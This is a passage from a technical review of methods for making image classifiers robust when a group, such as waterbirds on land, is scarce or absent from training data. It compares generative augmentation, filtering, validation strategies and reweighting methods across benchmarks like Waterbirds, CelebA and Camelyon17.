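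In this experiment, unlike the bird example, dark skin was missing from all seven classes, so skin type could not predict the condition. There was no shortcut to remove, and the classifiers only had to handle an unfamiliar appearance. The results show that a pretrained generator can supply a missing appearance, but the experiment did not test whether it can break a correlation.

Web-scale training covers common subjects far better than specialist ones. In a related test, where the training data did include dark skin, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier only on generated images. When the original Stable Diffusion made these images from text prompts, the classifier was right on 21.2% of the dark-skin photographs, not much better than the 14.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 69.6% when Stable Diffusion was given real photographs to redraw, and to 79.6% when it was also fine-tuned.

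A pretrained generator also has biases. Nam and colleagues cite reports that popular text-to-image models produce a very uneven mix of genders and races for prompts such as "childcare worker". If a prompt names only the class, the generator fills in the background, perhaps with one typical of that class. Luo and colleagues added images from the prompt "a photo of [class]" to Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%, though they ran this test only once.

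Fine-tuning the generator makes its images more like those in the real domain, but it may also reintroduce the correlation. If a generator learns a new word for a lesion only from images of light-skinned patients, the word may also come to mean light skin.

### Can clusters reveal a group with no members?

SAGE, a method by Luo and colleagues, is designed to identify which images to generate from the dataset itself. It clusters each class's CLIP embeddings with affinity propagation, which doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. Two of the clusters it found in Waterbirds had only 25 images each and seemed to show landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Generating more images for such small clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, before any retraining of the last layer.

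Luo and colleagues checked whether clusters match the confounder by measuring purity, the share of images that have the most common confounder value in their cluster. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence of a match because most birds appear on their typical background, so treating each class as one cluster would already give 86.0%. On CelebA this baseline is only 58.0%, so the clusters there do reflect the confounder.

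An absent group has no cluster, but comparing the clusters of different classes could still reveal that it is missing. If landbirds form forest clusters and lake clusters, while waterbirds form only lake clusters, a person may notice that there are no waterbirds in forests. That person has to recognize the same background in both classes and judge whether the missing combination is likely to occur when the model is used. For example, a dataset doesn't need penguins in rainforests. If the correlation is perfect, the two classes share no background, and the clusters don't show which differences between the classes are accidental.

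SAGE can improve accuracy on a missing group without generating images of that group. In the version of MetaShift that tests classifiers on cats and dogs beside shelves, no training image has a shelf, so no cluster has one either. The generated images still raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 70.3%, presumably because balancing the other backgrounds made the classifier rely less on backgrounds in general.

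### Filtering, and the problem of who judges

If a generator succeeds only some of the time, a developer can make extra images and discard the failures. CoInD's conformity for smiling men is 8.6%, so a perfect filter would keep about one image in twelve.

The obvious filter is the classifier that is already available, but that classifier is biased. Suppose a developer requests 100 waterbirds on land and the biased classifier is the one from the discussion of CFKD, with a score of 2 × background + 1 × bird:

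| What the image shows | Images | Score | Prediction | Value for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 60 | −3 | Landbird | Useful |
| Waterbird on water | 30 | 5 | Waterbird | Adds nothing |
| Landbird on land | 10 | −5 | Landbird | Wrong label |

A filter that keeps the images classified as "waterbird" discards all 60 useful images and keeps the 30 that add nothing. Retraining on those 30 and filtering again would not help, because the new classifier would have the same bias. The opposite rule keeps the images that the classifier gets wrong, which the penalty in FICS also favors. This rule keeps the 60 useful images but also the 10 with wrong labels. Telling these apart requires a classifier that responds to the bird, and DDB's pruning rule has the same weakness.

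Demirel and colleagues avoid the biased classifier by comparing each generated image with real training images in the feature space of a general-purpose vision model. Their trust score is T = R + F, and lower is better. R measures how far the image lies from real images in general. F measures whether it has the requested attributes. For each attribute, it uses the margin

M = d(requested value) − d(nearest other value)

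where d is the squared distance to the average of the real images with that value, adjusted for how much features vary within a value. The filter accepts an image if its score is no worse than the 95th percentile of the scores of real images.

One test of the filter used CelebA with four yes-or-no attributes and a generator trained on only 5 of the 16 combinations. The filter accepted 55% to 59% of the generated images, and these were 39% to 44% closer to real images of the requested combinations than a random selection was. On microscope images of cells, it accepted only 4% to 6%, with a similar improvement. The score can also be computed during generation. On CelebA, rejecting images a third of the way through saved two-thirds of the computation and still gave a 33% improvement.

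The averages in this score can also reflect the correlation. In the two-coordinate model with 490 landbirds on land, 10 on water and 500 waterbirds on water, the average waterbird is at (2, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.92, −1). A correctly generated waterbird on land, at (−2, 1), is at a plain squared distance of 16 from the average waterbird and about 4 from the average landbird, so it scores as a landbird. The adjustment for variation can correct this only if the background varies enough within a class.

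Comparing birds over the same background solves the problem in this example. The squared distance from (−2, 1) is 16 to the waterbirds on water at (2, 1) and 20 to the landbirds on water at (2, −1), so the bird now counts as a waterbird. Demirel and colleagues analyze this version in their theory but use the overall averages in practice, because those include more images. In this example, the same-background comparison uses only ten landbirds on water. If the correlation is perfect, there are no landbirds on water, and a person or a model trained on other data has to make the judgment.

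## Choosing and testing a model without examples of the group

Once the new images are ready, the developer has to choose a learning rate, a number of training epochs and often a method. Developers usually train several classifiers and compare them on validation images. These images normally come from the same source as the training images, so they lack the same group.

Suppose the validation set has 98 landbirds on land, 2 landbirds on water, no waterbirds on land and 100 waterbirds on water. The table shows the expected accuracy of three classifiers in percent. The "mixed" classifier labels every bird on land a landbird. When the background is water, it classifies by the bird itself and is right 95% of the time.

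| Classifier | All validation images | Worst class | Worst of the three groups | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 99 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 97 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Bird only | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Ordinary validation accuracy ranks the best classifier last. True worst-group accuracy would rank it first, but computing it requires images of waterbirds on land, which are missing. The lowest accuracy among the three remaining groups rules out the background-only classifier but can't distinguish between the other two classifiers. If the correlation is perfect, only two groups remain, and even this check fails because the background-only classifier scores 100% on both.

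### Tuning with two images per group

The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender shows that model selection is already unreliable when the minority groups are almost empty. Most of their validation sets had two images in each minority group, so the measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changed average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

The uncorrected Camelyon17 classifier had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on the test images. It made only two validation errors, both in the same minority group, so it must have classified both images in the other minority group correctly. Getting those two right by chance explains the difference between the validation and test averages.

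Trying more settings makes it more likely that a biased classifier will get a perfect validation score by luck. A classifier that is right about 30% of minority images has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting all four validation images right. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender searched over 156 combinations of 13 positions in the network, 2 classes, 2 ways of estimating the confounder's direction and 3 ways of summarizing the features. If all 156 classifiers were this biased and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be 72%. With the five penalty strengths they tried for GroupDRO, it would be 4%. A good classifier that is right 90% of the time would miss at least one of the four images in about a third of cases.

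Real classifiers tuned on the same images don't make independent errors, but the results are consistent with this account. On the version of CelebA hair color with one small group, P-ClArC had its best validation result when placed after the first layer, but its best test result when placed after the sixth. On Follicles, which has more minority images, the search selected a model with a test result of 76.6%, although changing only the estimate of the direction would have given 81.1%. Validation identified the best layer on Squares, where two images can represent a group fairly well because the features are simple.

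This problem affected RR-ClArC more because it has more settings, including a penalty strength that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. When Delzer and Bender used estimated group labels for CelebA smiling, the 20 models with the best validation scores had widely different test results. The model ranked twelfth did about as well as the best model tuned with true labels, but the one ranked first did much worse. On Follicles, choosing a model with estimated labels worked no better than choosing one at random.

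With GroupDRO and DFR, the search had fewer chances to select a model that scored well by luck, which probably helped GroupDRO produce steadier results. This favors methods with few settings, or settings fixed in advance. In the original RR-ClArC experiments, which had an empty group, the model was fine-tuned for a fixed ten epochs. But Delzer and Bender found that good settings for RR-ClArC did not carry over from one dataset to another, or even between two versions of the same dataset.

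### Minority images in the standard benchmarks

Many published results avoid this difficulty because their validation sets contain plenty of minority images. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A classifier that uses only the background scores 50% on this set, so even ordinary accuracy penalizes the shortcut.

This matters for claims that a method needs no group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds without group labels in training or validation, compared with 90.9% with them. The paper notes that the balanced validation set probably helped. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select models for every method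 it compares, even those that train without group labels. Neither paper shows what a developer could achieve with a validation set that has no waterbirds on land.

### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst, so computing it requires only class labels. Yang and colleagues tested it in a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. On six of the datasets, they compared validation measures for deciding when to stop training. Using worst-class accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average compared with using worst-group accuracy itself, while using ordinary accuracy reduced it by 15.0 points. On CelebA, the reductions were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

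CelebA suggests why this works. Only 15% of the validation images show blond people, so a classifier that rarely predicts "blond" can still have high overall accuracy. But it will do poorly on blond people, and probably worst on blond men. Choosing a model that recognizes more blond people therefore tends to improve accuracy on blond men too, even though they make up only 6% of the class.

All six datasets had at least 196 training images in every group, so the test provides little evidence about absent groups. In the bird example, selecting by worst-class accuracy favors the background-only classifier, which scores 98% against the other's 95%. Under perfect correlation, the background-only classifier scores 100% in both classes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels, which is reasonable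 if the validation set contains unlabeled minority images but not if it contains none.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces the missing group labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. It sorts the validation images by true class y and biased prediction b, then averages the accuracy of the new classifier f over all the cells:

balanced accuracy = (1/K²) Σ accuracy of f on images with class y and biased prediction b

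K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all pairs of y and b. A waterbird on land would usually fall in the cell "waterbird, predicted landbird". If the validation set has no waterbirds on land, that cell is empty or holds a few waterbirds that were hard to recognize for other reasons. Just Train Twice has the same weakness.

### Feedback accuracy

CFKD offers a measure that doesn't depend on minority images in the validation set. Bender and colleagues generate counterfactuals of the validation images and calculate

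feedback accuracy = N_correct / N_total

where N_total is the number of counterfactuals and N_correct is the number that the teacher accepts. Delzer and Bender used this measure to decide how long to fine-tune the classifier in CFKD.

A high value can still be misleading if the explainer fails to isolate a confounder. Suppose a round of CFKD has removed the influence of the background, but the photographs also have a warm or cool color cast that matches the type of bird. Code the bird and the cast as +1 or −1 each, and let the classifier's score be

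score = 1 × bird + 2 × cast

with a positive score meaning "waterbird". A waterbird with the usual cast scores 3. Changing the bird alone gives 1, which doesn't flip the decision. Changing the cast alone gives −1 and changing both gives −3, so either would flip it.

A generator trained on images in which bird and cast always go together will usually change both. If 190 of 200 counterfactuals change both and 10 change only the cast, the teacher sees a different bird in 190 and accepts those, so feedback accuracy is 190/200 = 95%. Yet every waterbird with the other cast scores −1, and the classifier gets them all wrong. The teacher could catch this by noting what else changed in the accepted images.

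A dataset can contain a second confounder by chance. In Delzer and Bender's Camelyon17 sample, every image with a black bar across part of it showed healthy tissue. They measured accuracy for only one confounder per dataset, as did Yang and colleagues in their benchmark. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one confounder can increase its reliance on another.

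Feedback accuracy is also affected by the teacher's mistakes, because the same teacher labels the counterfactuals used for training and judges those used for validation. If a pathologist consistently misreads one kind of cell, the classifier can learn that error and feedback accuracy will rise.

### Synthetic validation sets

A generator can also supply the missing validation images. In SAGE, Luo and colleagues retrain the last layer on balanced generated images, which they call a "validation set." These images serve as a second training set, so they can't provide an independent test.

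Someone also has to choose the size of this set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after retraining the last layer of an ERM network, without SAGE's other generated images. The three synthetic sets differ in the number of images per cluster.

| Dataset | ERM | Small synthetic set | Medium | Large | Real balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 85.9 | 89.7 |
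| CelebA | 44.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.4 | 69.5 |

The medium set was best on two datasets and the large set on the third, while the small set did worse than ERM on MetaShift. A developer with no real minority images could not have predicted this. The real set's low result on CelebA comes partly from using a single random subsample, whereas standard DFR averages over several.

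One could instead reserve some generated images for testing. If the same generator also supplied the training images, the measured accuracy will probably be too high. Suppose plants partly hide 30% of real waterbirds on land, and a classifier recognizes 90% of the visible birds and 40% of the hidden ones. Its accuracy on this group is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. If the generator never draws hidden birds, the synthetic test gives 90%.

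The error can be much larger if the classifier has learned to recognize generated images. If all real training birds on land are landbirds and all generated ones are waterbirds, the classifier can label birds on land by whether the image is generated. It would then get 100% on generated waterbirds on land and 0% on real ones. Testing with a different generator would make this shortcut easier to detect, though two generators trained on similar web images may share some traces and omissions.

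Failure on a synthetic test is more informative than success. A classifier that mislabels generated images in which a person can clearly see a waterbird has a problem worth investigating.

### What a small real test set can establish

Even a few real photographs of waterbirds on land can answer a question that none of these substitutes can. How precisely they answer it depends on their number. For an observed accuracy p on n images, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

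[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% to 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Twenty images from the missing group are enough to rule out a classifier that relies entirely on the background, since it would get almost none of them right, but they are too few to tell whether the true accuracy is 65% or 90%. Two hundred are enough for that, but too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points between two methods.

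These intervals assume that the images are independent and resemble those the classifier will be used on. Two hundred tissue images from two patients provide much less information than 200 images from 200 patients. The developer also has to keep the images out of model selection, because if many classifiers are compared on the same 20 images, the best score will usually be partly due to luck.

The test also needs landbirds on land. Without them, a classifier that labels every bird on land a waterbird would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues found a related tradeoff on several datasets, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class. A cancer detector with this tradeoff could find more tumors in the neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

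A developer with only a few real images can train on them, but those images are then no longer available for an independent test. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, about 60 labeled reference images were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds, almost as high as with the full reference set.

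## How these methods compare with those that use real samples from every group

A developer who has a few real images of waterbirds on land can give them more weight in training or generate more like them. Without any, the only options are to generate such images or infer the missing group from the other groups. The table lists what each family of methods needs for training. All of the methods also need some real minority images for a reliable final test.

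| Family | Real minority images | Group labels | Knowledge of the confounder | Generator | Teacher | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (GroupDRO, DFR) | From every group | Yes | Yes, to assign the labels | No | No | Low |
| CRM | Three of the four groups | All training images | Yes | No | No | Low |
| ClArC | One class with both confounder values | A sample of that class | Yes | No | No | Low per run, but many runs |
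| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabeled images with new combinations | None | No | No | A person to choose a model | Low |
| Sampling from text (FFR) | None | None | Yes, to write the prompts | Text-to-image model | No | Medium |
| Editing | None | Some methods | Yes, unless a model finds it | Editing model | No | Medium |
| CFKD | None | None | No | Usually trained on the dataset | Yes, one who knows the core feature | High |

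Delzer and Bender describe roughly how much computation the methods needed with about 800 training images. DFR converged within a few epochs. GroupDRO sometimes needed more than a thousand epochs, but never took more than two hours. P-ClArC took a minute or two per setting. Some RR-ClArC runs lasted over 200 epochs, with each epoch 10% to 100% slower than an ordinary one. CFKD needed the most computation.

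### Twenty exceptions among 1,000 images

Most of the direct evidence comes from the 2025 paper on CFKD. Except on Follicles, where they kept the natural imbalance, Bender and colleagues gave every method 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96, which leaves about ten images in each minority group. The table shows average group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
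|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| CelebA smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| CelebA hair color | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four of the five datasets, and RR-ClArC beat it on Camelyon17. CFKD's lead over the next best method was 16 points on Squares but less than 2 points on hair color.

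DiffAug alters training images with the same diffusion model that CFKD uses, but without regard to what the classifier has learned. It had no effect on three of the datasets, so the diffusion model alone was not enough. CFKD's improvement came from choosing changes that flip the classifier's decision and having a teacher check them.

The other correction methods received perfect group labels, while CFKD used its oracle. With only ten exceptions per group, the oracle may well have helped more than the labels.

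### Raising the correlation to 1

Bender and colleagues also varied the correlation from 0 to 1 on Squares and the smiling task, always with 1,000 images. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell sharply for the uncorrected classifier, DFR and RR-ClArC. CFKD's accuracy barely changed on Squares and fell moderately on the smiling task.

DFR and RR-ClArC cannot run at a correlation of 1, so CFKD was the only correction method the paper tested in this setting. DivDis had already worked on Waterbirds with both minority groups removed, using unlabeled images, so the paper's claim that no existing method could handle this setting is too strong.

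At the other end of the range, where the correlation is 0, all four groups are the same size and there is no shortcut to correct. CFKD still improved the classifier. Bender and colleagues suggest that it corrected other, unknown confounders. Alternatively, the oracle, which was trained on additional data, may have passed on general knowledge of the task. Either way, part of CFKD's advantage in the table may not come from correcting the designated confounder.

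### The reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison in 2026 with two versions of each dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the correlation, so two groups are scarce. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two confounder values and the other is split 98% to 2%, so 1,000 images form groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. This resembles the earlier example in which landbirds are balanced and waterbirds on land are absent, but here the scarce group still has ten images. In both versions, each scarce group has eight training images and two validation images.

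The table shows average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row averages the results over the four symmetric datasets, the four asymmetric ones and Follicles.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
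| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Hair color, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

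CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On symmetric Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 53.9% for GroupDRO and 68.7% for RR-ClArC. Worst-group accuracy may matter more for a cancer detector, because a high average is of little use to a hospital whose patients fall mostly into the worst group.

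This study shares an author with the other CFKD papers and repeats the CFKD accuracies of the 2025 paper, so it is not an independent confirmation. The two papers also report the same accuracies for GroupDRO and P-ClArC, but DFR's accuracy changed on four of the five shared datasets. For example, it fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles.

Delzer and Bender also tested DFR under unfavorable conditions. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on a balanced set of images that the network has not seen. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender built this set from the training images instead, which left 32 images on every dataset except Follicles. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. They also applied GroupDRO to a trained network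 instead of using it from the start, and suspect that it had the same problem.

On Follicles, the smallest group had 93 training images, so DFR's balanced set had 372. The network initially got only 81.6% of these right, which gave DFR errors to learn from. DFR reached 82.7% and CFKD reached 83.9%. The test set has only about 150 images, so one image in the smallest group changes the average by a point or two.

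### When nobody has group labels

To test how well the other methods work without true group labels, Delzer and Bender inferred the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. This gave usable labels in five of the nine cases, but not in the other four, which included both versions of hair color.

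The table shows average group accuracy over those five cases, in percent.

| Labels | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 69.6 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| Inferred | 65.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 85.0 |

The average losses are small, but inferred labels sometimes worked poorly. On Follicles, they lowered RR-ClArC from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. On the smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. The inferred labels were nearly perfect on Squares, where the confounder is the brightness of the whole background.

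Bender, Kunz and colleagues add one dataset to this evidence, a NICO++ task in which a classifier must tell crocodiles from lizards and the background is the confounder. Even the best method, CFKD with DiDAE, removed only 16.3% of the remaining error, compared with 10.7% for RR-ClArC and 5.4% for GroupDRO. DFR had no effect, and P-ClArC made the classifier slightly worse. The paper's comparison on Squares reuses the earlier results for the competing methods, so it adds no evidence about them.

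### Smaller gains on a foundation model

These two studies trained all their networks from scratch. Bender and colleagues also used 1,000 images from Camelyon17 to correct classifiers built on UNI, the foundation model for pathology images. The table shows average group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Network trained from scratch | UNI, fine-tuned | UNI, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.3 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
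| DFR | 71.9 | 68.3 | 73.6 |
| CFKD | 78.7 | 70.6 | 75.2 |

CFKD removed about half of the error of the small network trained from scratch, but only 8% and 16% of the error of the two UNI classifiers. The small network started 15 points behind frozen UNI and, as a result, finished 3.5 points ahead of it. DFR also improved the UNI classifiers less, so the difficulty isn't specific to generated images. UNI may encode the hospital's stain in many of its features, which would make it hard for a simple classifier to avoid using the stain.

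Foundation models don't always limit CFKD in this way. With DiDAE, CFKD removed most of the error of linear classifiers on Squares and hair color. In these experiments, the edits changed the same embedding that the classifiers used.

### When real minority images are plentiful

Reweighting has a much better chance of working on the standard benchmarks, because the networks are pretrained on ImageNet and Waterbirds has real minority images for both training and validation. Yadav and colleagues compared methods on Waterbirds, the version of MetaShift with shelves in the test images, and foxes and wolves from NICO++. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

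| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Foxes and wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| DDB | 88.4 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Background randomization | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds, four of the five corrections are within a point of each other, so a developer with this much real data can use DFR, which retrains only one layer. The result for foxes and wolves is similar. Both animals appear on all four training backgrounds, so no combination is missing from the training data. The test uses autumn scenes and dim light instead.

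MetaShift is different because its training set has no exceptions to the spurious correlation that could be given more weight. On this dataset, background randomization beat DFR by almost 9 points, and Decompose-and-Compose, which recombines parts of real images without a generator, beat it by 5.5. Most of the advantage therefore came from creating new combinations of any kind. The 3.4-point gap between the two methods is not much larger than the variation between runs.

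As in DDB's own test, the results don't show how well the methods do on the missing combinations, and the corrections could use real validation images with shelves.

### Removing a confounder described in words

Some methods use neither extra images nor group labels. They use a text description of the confounder to remove it from a pretrained model's embeddings. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several of these methods on UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. The dataset has two confounders, the background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

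A linear classifier trained on CLIP's unmodified embeddings correctly classified 38.7% of the images in the worst group where both confounders are misleading. The same kind of classifier did worse when trained on embeddings corrected by any of four earlier methods (PRISM, PRISM-mini, RoboShot and FairerCLIP), with accuracies between 3.2% and 11.3%.

Part of the problem was that three of the methods relied on a language model to guess the confounders. The makers of the dataset had pasted in the second object, so the model had no basis for guessing it. Even when Mertia and colleagues gave PRISM the true confounders, its accuracy rose only from 3.2% to 17.7%, less than half that of the uncorrected embeddings. The directions for the two confounders overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. Removing several directions can also erase information about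 the car.

The outcome depends on the classifier. CLIP can also classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on the dataset. Used this way, it scored 0% without correction. FairerCLIP raised this to 58.1% and a method called SEM to 61.3%, compared with 38.7% for the trained linear classifier.

Mertia and colleagues' own method does not need the confounder's name. It looks for pairs of training images that have different labels but very similar embeddings. Only 18% of all pairs with different labels share a background or a second object, but 95% of the most similar ones do. The method then learns a linear map W that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together, by minimizing

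L = average over P of max(0, s_ij − m₁) + average over Q of max(0, m₂ − s_ij)

P is the set of similar pairs with different labels, Q is the set of dissimilar pairs with the same label, and s_ij is the cosine similarity after the map. The margins m₁ and m₂ determine how far the pairs move. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2%.

This method still needs some images that break the correlation, because a landbird and a waterbird can share a background only if one of them is such an exception. In the earlier training set with 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, 9,800 of the 250,000 pairs with different labels share a background. If waterbirds on land are absent and there are 500 waterbirds on water, 5,000 pairs share a background, which is always water. If the correlation is perfect, no pairs with different labels share a background, and the method would push apart pairs that are similar for other reasons.

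Changing the pretrained model helped about as much as the best correction. Without any correction, a linear classifier on UrbanCars scored 62.9% with SigLIP and 80.7% with DINOv3, two alternatives to CLIP. A developer who has no training images from a minority group could try changing the model first, since this doesn't require any.

### Which comparisons had an empty group

Few of the experiments that compare augmentation with reweighting had a group with no training images. The table covers the experiments in this section and two from earlier sections.

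| Experiment | Real exceptions in training | Empty group? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, main comparison and UNI | About 8 per scarce group, more on Follicles | No |
| Bender and colleagues, correlation of 1 | None | Yes, but no reweighting method could run |
| Delzer and Bender | 8 per scarce group, more on Follicles | No |
| Bender, Kunz and colleagues, Camelyon17 | None | Yes, but only explainers were compared |
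| Yadav and colleagues, Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water | No |
| Yadav and colleagues, MetaShift | None | Yes, but the test used a third setting |
| Mertia and colleagues | A small share of each dataset | No |
| CRM with one group deleted | None in that group | Yes, with GroupDRO on the other groups |
| DivDis on Waterbirds | None | Yes, but DFR received 128 labeled images |

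This gap is hard to avoid, because reweighting needs real images from the minority group, and here there are none to weight. A fairer comparison would measure how many of those images reweighting needs to match augmentation that uses none.

### What a few real images are worth

Mertia and colleagues studied a closely related question using BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the class is young or old and the confounder is another demographic attribute. They varied the share of training images that break the correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and all results use CLIP as the pretrained model.

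| Share of exceptions | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, uncorrected | 78.0 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Linear classifier, Mertia and colleagues' correction | 84.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 95.9 |
| SEM, no training images | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |

The uncorrected classifier's accuracy rose by almost 5 points each of the first two times the share of exceptions doubled. SEM's accuracy stays the same because it depends only on what CLIP had already learned. SEM is more accurate than the uncorrected classifier when the share of exceptions is at most 2%, but less accurate at 5%. In this task, outside knowledge therefore helped about as much as having 2% to 3% real exceptions. SEM generates no images, so this figure can't be applied directly to augmentation, but methods that use real exceptions would probably also outperform a generator once exceptions became common enough.

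The CFKD experiments fit this pattern. Bender and colleagues increased the number of images while keeping the correlation at 0.96, so the number of images that went against the correlation grew too. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images and improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, but they had not caught up with it at the largest size tested.

A real image is also more useful if the network has not already memorized it, so the eight images per group could have helped DFR more if the developer had held them out of training.

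In the skin lesion experiment, 56 photographs of dark skin helped two of three classifiers more than 6,140 generated images did, and all three did best with both. This is only one comparison, and none of the experiments in this section gradually replaces real minority images with generated ones, so they don't show how many generated images it generally takes to match one real image.

### When to collect real images

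The cost of collecting depends mainly on how rare the missing group is in sources that the developer can search. If a share q of the photographs in an archive show a waterbird on land, and a person needs t seconds to check each one, finding k of them takes about

k × t / q seconds

Suppose the developer wants 60 images and takes two seconds to check each candidate. The search takes 40 minutes if 5% of the archive qualifies, a little over three hours at 1%, and about 33 hours at 0.1%. Judging 4,000 counterfactuals takes five and a half hours by the earlier estimate, so on these assumptions collecting real images is quicker if more than about 0.6% of the archive qualifies. Collecting also requires no generator. Searching the archive first with a model such as CLIP could raise the share of useful images, although the model may miss waterbirds on land if it too relies on the background.

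Sometimes a developer can produce the missing group directly. In the two-hospital example, the second hospital could send some of its cancer tissue to the first for staining and scanning. Twenty such slides would be real examples of cancer with the first hospital's stain, and nobody would have to judge whether a generator had preserved the cells. Producing the missing group is easier when the spurious feature is a watermark, because the developer can add it to pictures of the other class.

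The first real images from the missing group should go into the test set. With 200 of them, a developer could keep half for testing and use the rest for DFR. DFR's balanced set would then have 400 images, 100 from each of the four groups, which is about as many as in the Follicles experiment where DFR nearly matched CFKD.

Generation makes more sense when the group is very rare, when collecting real samples would be dangerous or invasive, or when the classifier has to be ready before the first cases appear. The group should also combine familiar things in a new way, such as ducks in a forest, because a pretrained generator is more likely to draw those correctly than an unusual kind of tumor.
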